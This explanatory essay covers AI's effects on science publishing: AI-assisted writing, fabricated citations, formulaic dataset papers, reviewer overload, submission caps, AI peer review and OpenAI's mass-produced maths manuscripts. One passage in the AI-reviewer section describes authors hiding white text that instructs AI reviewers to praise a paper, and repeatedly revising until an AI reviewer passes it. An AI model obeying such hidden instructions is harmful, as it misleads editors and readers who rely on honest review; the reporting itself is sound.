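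Word counts reveal almost nothing about whether a paper is right, since "the drug reduced deaths" and "the drug increased deaths" differ by only one word. Finding errors requires following the argument. *To Err Is Human* (2025) attempted this with a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which it applied to 2,500 published machine learning papers. The checker found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, and the number had risen over time. Human experts confirmed 83 per cent of a sample of its findings, which would leave about 3.9 real mistakes per paper, plus any that it missed. The sample starts in 2018, so errors were common before language models. The count also gives a typo in an equation the same weight as a fatal flaw.

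Averages can also hide repetition. If half the papers in a field of 100,000 were close copies of the other half, a random pair would consist of a paper and its copy only about once in 100,000 draws, so the copies would barely change the average distance between papers.

The data also include only three yearly figures after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues accept that these figures put an upper limit on any acceleration in the decline of diversity but don't rule one out. The data end in 2025, before arXiv's record months of 2026.

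### Passages that resemble earlier work

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) sampled 300 papers a year on each of eight subjects, including medicine, chemistry and machine learning, from the open-access database CORE. To detect repetition, they looked for each paper's closest matches among 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. They kept that number constant, so the growth of the literature could not by itself create more matches.

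They cut the papers into overlapping passages of 160 words and mapped each by meaning, much as Hao and colleagues mapped titles and abstracts. Two passages matched if they were close enough on the map and shared at least six distinctive terms. They excluded pairs that shared an author or five identical words in a row, so the method detects similar content in different wording but not direct copying.

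Passages that matched an earlier paper made up 0.43 per cent of the average paper in 2015–2020 and 1.34 per cent in 2025, or about 22 and 67 words in a paper of 5,000 words. A quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one match. The later paper cited the earlier one in only about 5 per cent of the matched pairs. The comparison covered 3,000 papers, which are a small part of any literature, and more matches would turn up in a larger comparison, so the trend matters more than the level.

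Passages may be similar only because they use standard phrasing, so Doron-Arad and Mossel also tested whether they expressed the same idea. An AI model summarised each passage in a short statement, and another compared the statements without seeing the passages. In 2025, 139 pairs expressed essentially the same idea, compared with about 26 a year in 2015–2020. The 139 pairs came from a sample of 2,400 papers, at most 6 per cent of which were involved. The shared idea could also be background rather than a paper's main finding.

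The data best fit a rise that began in 2021, a year before most researchers had a chatbot. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models probably sped up a convergence that had already begun, though their data cannot establish the cause. They found a smaller rise, from 1.56 to 2.97 per cent, in a second database, Europe PMC. Both samples are the top results of keyword searches, so they may not represent science as a whole.

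A narrower study, *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026), measured an article's novelty by how much its abstract differs in meaning from others. It found that novelty fell by 0.18 standard deviations among authors at institutions in countries where English is not dominant, relative to authors in countries where it is. That is enough to move a typical article from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. Because the comparison is relative, it does not establish that novelty fell overall.

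### How much biomedical writing involves AI

By December 2025, 89 per cent of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing, according to an estimate by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They analysed 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central for 379 words that language models favour. From each word's trend in 2018–2022, they projected the share of papers, p, that would contain it if nobody used a language model. If the actual share is q, the share of papers with AI assistance is at least

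(q − p) / (1 − p).

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share of papers written with AI assistance by comparing how often words appeared with how often they would have been expected to appear without AI. For a single word, the minimum share is the proportion of papers that now contain it among those that would otherwise have lacked it. The word "these", for example, appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33 per cent, so at least 25 per cent of abstracts had assistance (0.17/0.67). Any one word will be missing from most assisted papers, but nearly all of them will contain at least one word from a large enough set. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with many sets of words and took the highest reliable result. They estimated that 19 per cent of full papers had assistance in 2023, 52 per cent in 2024 and 77 per cent in 2025 as a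 whole.

The estimate is sensitive to the projection. The share of papers containing at least one word from one set rose from 83 per cent in 2022 to 95 per cent in 2025. If that share would have stayed at 83 per cent without language models, 71 per cent of papers had assistance. If it would have risen to 87 per cent because people had begun to pick up the vocabulary themselves, the estimate falls to 62 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that surveys also find high use. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70 per cent of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

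A paper can show signs of AI assistance even if AI polished just one paragraph. Holzwarth and colleagues sampled random 255-word passages and estimated that, in December 2025, 68 per cent of those from discussion sections involved assistance, compared with 32 per cent of those from methods sections. Over all of 2025, the share of assisted papers was 37 per cent in mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent elsewhere. These differences suggest that much of the assistance is with language.

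AI assistance is so common that its use does not show that a paper is bad, because most good papers are written with it too. It also does not translate directly into more publications. As AI assistance spread to most biomedical papers, the number of health science papers in Bekkerman and colleagues' sample rose by slightly less each year than before, although the pandemic and limited journal space may have held the total down.

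### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes suggest references to works that do not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for such references and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

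The rate has risen steeply, but the latest figure is still only 0.36 per cent of papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references across the whole period and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or one in 24,000. Some papers had a much higher share, including one in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

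These rates are probably too low. The audit excluded references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so the audit may have missed many fabrications. Practical Neurology noted that the team did not estimate how many. The team also could not determine what caused the fabrications. It listed careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale) as possibilities.

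In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central and arrived at a much larger estimate. Databases always lack some real works, so they measured how far the share of references they could not find had risen above its level before language models, and attributed only the excess to fabrication.

| Source of papers | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Roughly one in |
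|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 260 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 480 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from these four sources contained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their rate for PubMed Central is about 18 times the one Topaz's team found in early 2026, probably mainly because the methods differ. Topaz's team counted individual fabrications under restrictive rules, while Zhao and colleagues counted any excess of titles they could not find, which might include real works with badly garbled titles. The true rate in biomedicine may lie between the two.

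Most of the affected papers are not entirely fake. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be found rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half could not be found rose by only 0.1 points. A paper with one invented reference among 50 may still report a sound experiment, although the invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the text.

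Fabricated references can roughly indicate how much unchecked AI output papers contain. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, language models invented between 20 and 91 per cent of the references they suggested. If models invent a fifth of their suggestions and authors paste them in unchecked, a fabrication rate of 0.39 per cent implies that about 2 per cent of all references on arXiv were added this way. If newer models invent only a twentieth, the same rate implies about 8 per cent. Fabricated references could therefore become less common because models improve, even if authors are no more careful.

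Zhao and colleagues also connect nonexistent citations to rising output. Authors who cited nonexistent works had previously published much less than authors of comparable papers, but had caught up by 2025. On arXiv, their output grew 1.93 times as much as the comparison group's. Some of that difference in growth would probably exist without AI, because early-career researchers usually have more room to increase their output than established ones.

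### Formulaic papers from public health data

Since the early 2020s, researchers have published many similar papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which the US government interviews, examines and tests thousands of people every two years. Anyone can download the data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers from the previous decade that link a single factor in the survey to a single health condition. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

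The typical paper follows a template, reporting that some blood measurement or habit is associated with some disease. The latest survey contains over 700 variables. If someone tests 700 factors that have nothing to do with depression, about 35 will appear related to it at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and each could become a paper. Statisticians demand stronger evidence when people run many tests, but someone who publishes one link at a time can avoid that requirement.

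Suchak and colleagues applied it to 28 papers that each reported a factor associated with depression. In the method they used, the p-value of the weakest of m results is multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is about 3.9 for 28 results. The weakest link, with blood pressure, went from a p-value of 0.044 to 0.173. Only 13 of the 28 links remained statistically significant. The other 15 are not necessarily false, but the evidence for them is weak. The correction may even have been too lenient, since nobody knows how many links people tested and left unpublished.

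Many of the papers also used only part of the available data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one blood marker of inflammation, only 4 used every available year. Two of the 14 linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Researchers who can choose the years freely have more chances to find a link.

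Papers based on other datasets show similar growth. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health and biomedical datasets and identified nine for which the number of papers had risen well above its earlier trend. Papers based on these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the trend predicted. Titles became more uniform. Among papers that used CDC WONDER, a US database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 to 69 per cent. Much of the growth came from China, but papers based on TriNetX, a network of patient records, came mostly from the United States.

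Spick and colleagues call the additional papers low-value, but they did not read them individually. They acknowledge that some growth may have good causes, such as UK Biobank's release of new data, and they cannot distinguish paper mills from individuals using chatbots. The timing suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. Single-factor NHANES papers had already increased about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Ready-made software for downloading and analysing NHANES data was already available.

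Even if all 11,577 papers were worthless, they would be a small part of biomedical publishing. They equal 1.4 per cent of the about 800,000 papers a year covered by the audit in *The Lancet*, which drew on PubMed Central's open-access collection alone. The problem is much greater for anyone who relies on these datasets, because the additional papers make up half of what researchers published from them in 2025. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have stopped considering studies based solely on NHANES. This may reduce the number of formulaic papers, but it also excludes careful researchers whose only data come from the survey.

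## Reviewer overload and crowded literatures

Even when a journal rejects a formulaic paper, an editor has to read the abstract and reviewers may have to read the rest, time they could have spent on better work. Congestion is the loss of speed or accuracy that occurs when there are more submissions than people can properly review and read. It could turn the small benefit of additional weak papers into a net loss, because much of the harm they do is to other people's work.

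### A queue and a filter

Suppose a journal can deal with 100 papers a month. Papers arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in months, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Papers arriving per month | Average time to a decision | Papers in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
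| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a month |

Suppose a journal can handle 100 papers a month. If submissions rise from 80 a month to 95, an increase of less than a fifth, the average paper takes four times as long because the journal has lost most of its spare capacity. When a busy week leaves 20 more papers than usual on the editor's desk, a journal that receives 80 a month can clear them in a month. One that receives 95 can clear only 5 of them a month, so it needs four months, and by then there has probably been another busy week. If submissions stay above 100 a month, the backlog keeps growing.

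The model represents the journal as a single desk that handles one paper at a time, so the delays it predicts, a few days, are far too short. But waiting times also rise steeply near full capacity in more realistic models.

A conference has to announce decisions by a fixed date, so it can't take longer to review papers when submissions rise. Its organisers must give each reviewer more papers or recruit less experienced reviewers, which makes the decisions less accurate.

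Suppose reviewers pass 80 per cent of sound papers and 20 per cent of weak ones, and a conference receives 100 of each. It accepts 80 sound papers and 20 weak ones, so 80 per cent of accepted papers are sound. If weak submissions triple and the pass rates stay the same, it accepts 80 sound papers and 60 weak ones, and the sound share falls to 57 per cent. A reader would then have to read an average of 17 or 18 accepted papers to find ten sound ones, instead of 12 or 13.

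If the conference has room for all 140 papers that pass, it still accepts every sound paper it would have accepted before. If it has room for only 100 and picks them at random, about 23 sound papers lose their places. Overworked reviewers may also make more mistakes. If they pass 70 per cent of sound papers and 30 per cent of weak ones, only 44 per cent of the papers that pass are sound. To restore the original share of 80 per cent without rejecting more sound papers, they would have to pass only about 1 weak paper in 17.

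### The load on conferences, journals and preprint sites

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. They came from 75,000 authors, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 people, so the supply of reviewers kept pace with submissions, at least in number.

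Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose by 68 per cent, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, while the number of reviewers rose by only 18 per cent, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to ICLR's fact sheet. In a retrospective on the 2026 process, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four each. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 24.5 per cent of them, about the same share as in earlier years, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). When a conference's acceptance rate stays steady, the number of published papers to read grows at the same rate as submissions.

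Submissions to ICLR 2027 seem to have tripled to 60,000. This unofficial figure comes from a social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026), who attached a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou saying it was more than in all previous years combined. Zhou's table lists 55,972 submissions for 2026, which conflicts with ICLR's own count but makes sense as a running total since 2013. If 60,000 is right, the 18,054 people who reviewed in 2026 would each have to write about 13 reviews to give every paper as many reviews as before.

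Recruiting more reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. In its explanation of the 2027 submission rules, ICLR points out that new reviewers may not recognise common mistakes in experiments or know whether a finding is new. Much of machine learning's growth came before AI tools could do much research. But people who don't understand a subject can now use these tools to generate what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects", and many established researchers feel pressure to use them to publish more.

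About 20 per cent of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review. These papers used reviewers' time without supplying any reviewers. The organisers rejected a quarter of them before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Many were still excellent, so the conference could not safely reject the whole group.

*ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, collected authors' complaints about the first round of ICLR 2027 reviews. One reviewer asked for an explanation of "standard deviation", and another admitted to lacking the background to judge the paper. People share such stories because they are absurd, so the stories don't show how common bad reviews are.

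Some of the papers were unfinished. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with apparent placeholders or missing results, and more than a dozen similar papers on arXiv. In one arXiv paper, the abstract reports a 100 per cent success rate at proving theorems, but the table behind it is captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers or that their authors meant to deceive anyone. Twenty papers are a tiny share of 60,000, even if the search missed some. They were also easy to catch because the authors had left the captions in, and without such a caption, a table of invented results can look just like a real one.

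The strain extends beyond AI conferences. In December 2026 the computational biologist Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, described submitting a paper on bioinformatics software to a journal that rejected it unread. The editors wrote that submissions had risen dramatically and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal in six months, and was refusing more review requests than ever. This is only one rejection, but it illustrates the choice a journal faces when submissions exceed its reviewing capacity for long. It can let the backlog grow or reject some papers unread, in which case good papers may fare no better than bad ones.

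Moderators at preprint sites are also struggling, even though these sites do not review papers. According to Boboris, arXiv's submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. SocArXiv, a preprint site for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), said the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and give the site time to write an AI policy.

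Checking work can take far more effort than producing it. A language model can invent a reference in a second, but in 2026 ICLR had at least three people look at every paper whose references were flagged by its software for detecting fabricated citations. This was because the software also flagged many genuine citations, such as those to foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated. *Science*'s commentary *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) argues that this kind of human checking is making publishing slower and more expensive.

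### Readers' attention in large fields

Papers that pass review then compete for readers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that a field can publish so many papers that new ideas fail to catch on. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones they already know, so authors tie their work closely to those, and papers whose ideas don't fit go unread. New ideas also compete with one another, and if too many arrive at once, none gains enough of a following to spread through the field.

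Chu and Evans tested this argument on 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014. They treated each of the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database as a field, and compared years in which a field had few new papers with years in which it had many.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
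| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |
| Papers with a disruption score in the top 5 per cent | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1 per cent | 9 years | Under 1 year |

In large fields, the most-cited papers kept their position. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The less-cited half's share fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent. The few new papers that reached the top of a large field did so almost at once. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that papers no longer rise gradually as readers find them in other papers' reference lists.

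A larger field can produce more highly disruptive papers even if they make up a smaller share of its output. By the shares in the table, a field with 1,000 papers a year produces 88 highly disruptive ones, and a field with 100,000 produces 600. The disruption scores also come from the same family of citation measures as the CD index and may share its faults.

The most-cited papers can also stay the same while a field advances. Chu and Evans mention that one 1976 paper, which describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. Researchers cite it because they still use the method, and few people would call molecular biology stagnant.

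The ranking of the most-cited papers may be more stable in large fields partly because chance affects it less. If the leading papers in a small field each get about 20 citations a year, random variation of four or five citations will often reorder them. If the leading papers in a large field each get about 2,000, random variation is only about 2 per cent, so their order hardly changes, even if people in both fields choose what to read in the same way.

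Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an older field might settle on a set of classic papers whatever its size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they allowed for differences between subjects and for the calendar year. A tenfold rise in papers then raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.25 for the same increase, so field size explains little more than a third of the pattern. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same people cited the top papers more often as the field grew, so newcomers with different habits can't account for the whole shift.

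Submissions to arXiv in September 2026 were 63 per cent above their earlier trend. If a whole field grew by that much, the adjusted estimate implies, as a rough guide, that the correlation would rise by about 0.02, equivalent to three years of ageing. Sixfold growth, like that of arXiv's AI category, would raise it by about 0.07, equivalent to 12 years. Both figures hold only if field size causes the effect and the effect works the same way now as it did before 2014. On these numbers, crowding gradually slows most fields and is a more serious problem in AI research.

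Kusumegi and colleagues found that Bing's chatbot led readers to newer and less-cited works. If AI search keeps doing this, it could offset some of the crowding.

### Limits on submissions

Chu and Evans doubt that anyone could simply cut the number of papers. They warn that if employers keep rewarding researchers in the same way, limits might lead authors to drop their boldest work and publish their safest. They would prefer that universities reward fewer, deeper papers and that leading journals reserve space for unfamiliar ideas. Such changes would take years, so arXiv and the conferences have adopted limits anyway.

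Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions a month in any field. A rejected paper counts toward the limit because moderators still had to look at it, 闻 explains. A 2024 rule still limits each person to three submissions in progress at once. Boboris calls the new cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

arXiv had already tightened its rules in other ways. Computer scientists must get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them, and The Decoder notes that arXiv may extend this to other fields. Authors also risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, such as a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce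 it on such a scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported.

Avasthi objects that under the cap, the amount of science entering the record is set by "human bandwidth instead of by how much science is being done". She argues that the record will fall further behind the research every month, and that the people who work fastest will reach the limit first. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a paper mill can avoid it by taking turns, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work may have to hold one back. arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the cap.

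Her criticism of the design is convincing, because the cap applies to everyone even though arXiv blames a small share of authors for much of the strain. But the cap does not yet determine how much science enters the record. It allows each person two submissions a month, or 24 a year, which is far more than most researchers write, and arXiv received a record number of submissions in the cap's first month. Her objection will be stronger if AI enables many researchers to do enough sound work for three or four papers a month.

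ICLR set its own limits for 2027. Each person could be an author on at most 20 submissions, and on only one that had no author qualified to review. ICLR warned that it would reject papers at random until every author was within the limits, so authors who exceeded them risked losing their best paper and had good reason to choose which papers to submit. But fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and the limits evidently did not stop total submissions from growing. ICLR acknowledges that the limits may also encourage people to offer authorship to qualified reviewers who did not work on the paper.

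ICLR also requires authors to review. Each submission must have an author who reviews at least three papers, unless none is eligible, and anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six. The average paper received about four reviews in 2026, so an author who submits one paper and reviews three supplies nearly as many reviews as the paper receives. This handles congestion better than a cap because the supply of reviews grows with the number of papers, but it can lead reluctant reviewers to write careless reviews.

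### AI reviewers

In a survey that Verma cites, more than half of researchers said they used AI tools when reviewing papers. ICLR allows this for 2027 if reviewers disclose it and submit their own original assessment and their full exchange with the model. Reviewers who submit an AI-generated review with false claims may have all their own submissions rejected.

For its 2026 conference, AAAI itself commissioned AI reviews, giving each of 22,977 papers at least two human reviews and one from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The system produced all its reviews in less than 24 hours. In a survey afterwards, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions on how to improve a paper. About half of the committee members who answered thought the AI had found problems that people would have missed. About one in seven had changed their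 evaluation because of the AI review, while more than half had not.

These answers record opinions, and nobody checked them against an independent judgement of the papers. Respondents also found that the AI tended to exaggerate minor issues. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin quoted by 机器之心, says a language model can find a hundred limitations in even the best paper ever written, but seems unable to tell which of them undermine its main result. Conferences have nonetheless begun to treat AI reviews as routine. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists a date on which authors receive an AI review along with their other reviews.

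*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of AI reviewing. It compares AI and human reviews of 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. The human reviews set a high standard, since 88 per cent of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality.

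King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a custom prompt and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the reviews without being told who had written them. Because AI judges may rate AI prose more highly, King and Worthington also repeated the comparison with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and asked former journal editors to judge a sample. The AI reviews scored higher on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

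Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which AI had written, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington's result is strong evidence that AI can give authors better advice than experts do. It is weaker evidence that AI can decide what to publish, because rapidPeer's reviewers are instructed not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. A reviewer might improve every paper with excellent suggestions without being able to tell which ones should be published. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if every journal used them.

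In a study that Verma led, AI did badly at deciding which papers to accept. The researchers gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, along with the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all the papers. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two-thirds, though the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. However, the researchers did not tell the models how many papers to accept, and organisers could correct for leniency by taking only the highest-scoring quarter. That would work if the models ranked the papers well, but acceptance rates don't show whether they did. All six models are also older than the one King and Worthington tested.

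Authors may also try to deceive AI reviewers. King and Worthington list vulnerability to manipulation among the known weaknesses of AI reviewers, and Ananya (2026) reported on the problem for *Science News* in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. For example, an author can use white text that people do not see to instruct the AI to praise the paper.

Authors may not need a trick to get a weak paper past an AI reviewer if they can test revisions on the same model. Suppose the model passes a weak paper 20 per cent of the time, and each cosmetic revision gives the paper a fresh chance. After ten attempts, the paper has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89). Real attempts would not be fully independent, so the chance would be lower, but authors could make hundreds of attempts at almost no cost.

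The same access can help honest authors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which several conferences have offered to authors before the submission deadline, gives private comments that reviewers never see. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results from ICML, another machine learning conference. Among respondents with theoretical results, 35.4 per cent said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31 per cent had run new experiments because of it. People who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer. But if even a tenth of authors repair a real gap before they submit, reviewers receive better papers without doing any extra work.

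### Whether congestion will last

Congestion could be temporary, because language models first made papers easier to write and may later make them easier to check. In the earlier example, weak submissions tripled and reviewers let through 60 weak papers instead of 20. An AI check that caught two-thirds of those 60 without rejecting any sound papers would bring the sound share back to 80 per cent. It would have to catch faults that reviewers miss, but it would not need to replace them or be right about every paper.

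Some kinds of checking can probably be automated soon. Software can already look up references, and AI can test whether a paper's statistics follow from its data and whether its code produces the reported figures. In mathematics, reviewers don't have to verify each step of a machine-checked proof. Computing and mathematics have the worst overload, but they will probably also get automated checking first, because a computer can examine most of what their papers contain.

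Making papers easier to check will take longer in laboratory and clinical research. Neither a person nor an AI can tell from a well-made table whether anyone treated the patients or ran the samples, and repeating the experiment may cost as much as doing it the first time. Avasthi suggests that authors attach raw data, code and instrument records, and that papers with these records move through moderation faster. Honest researchers already have them, while fabricating a convincing set for hundreds of papers would take a lot of work. If journals required the records, weak papers would be harder to produce, which would help as much as making them easier to check. But people could use AI to forge the records too, so the requirement might need frequent updating.

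Some of the work will remain even if machines can establish that a paper is correct. ICLR distinguishes correctness from significance (whether a finding is new, unexpected and important), which it regards as entirely subjective. AI can suggest what to read, but researchers still have to decide which questions matter to them, and they have limited time to read the answers. Reviewer overload is therefore more likely to be temporary than competition for readers is. It could still last for years, because journals have to trust a new kind of check before relying on it, and authors will keep adapting to whatever check journals use.

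## Direct evidence of AI's contribution to research

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem that the model had solved or made progress on. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

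AI's role in these results is also fairly clear. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Mathematicians had posed the problems, some of them decades earlier, and the model found the arguments, which is the part of the research that faster drafting does not affect.

### What the 722 manuscripts contain

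Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. They estimated that 63 per cent of the 372 problems had full solutions and another 27 per cent had solutions to special cases.

| | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved | About 234 | 5.9% |
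| Problems solved in special cases | About 100 | 2.5% |
| Manuscripts | 722 | |

OpenAI's release contains almost two manuscripts for every problem with a result and about three for every full solution, so counting each manuscript as a solved problem would overstate the number of full solutions about threefold. OpenAI did not necessarily pad the release, since a long argument may need supporting papers.

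Ordinary paper counts don't include a figure like the 4,000. Researchers seldom publish their failed attempts, so nobody can tell from the number of papers in a field how often its methods work. But even success rates mean little unless we know which problems people chose and how much computing they used on each. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent, five times as high.

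The results also differ greatly in importance. According to Leech and colleagues, they cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, and at least three of the results might be good enough to earn a Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours. OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts the next day. A paper count gives the three best results and the three withdrawn manuscripts the same weight.

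OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000, but that figure covers only the successful attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $11,000 per result, since it made about 11 attempts for each one (4,000/372). That is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary, and many of these problems had gone unsolved for much longer than a year.

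The number of results grew quickly. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an earlier model, at a total cost of about $2,000. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and two weeks later it posted results on 372. These figures don't measure how quickly the models improved, because OpenAI selected the first ten results and may have tried many more problems each time. But they do show that the number of new results now depends partly on how many problems a company decides to try.

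Hardly any of this appears in the usual statistics. OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so arXiv's record October total does not include them. Including them would have raised that total by only 1.7 per cent. Under arXiv's cap of two submissions a month, one person would need 30 years to post them all.

### How far a computer check goes

About 45 per cent of the papers came with some code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about such proofs. Lean requires a precise statement of the theorem and a proof written in steps that the computer can follow. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more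 stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

A proof can be correct but prove a different statement from the one intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

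Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before the model had finished. As of 12 November, many of the remaining 250 or so theorems had not gone through all the checks that Xena recommends, though Xena has no reason to expect these checks to fail.

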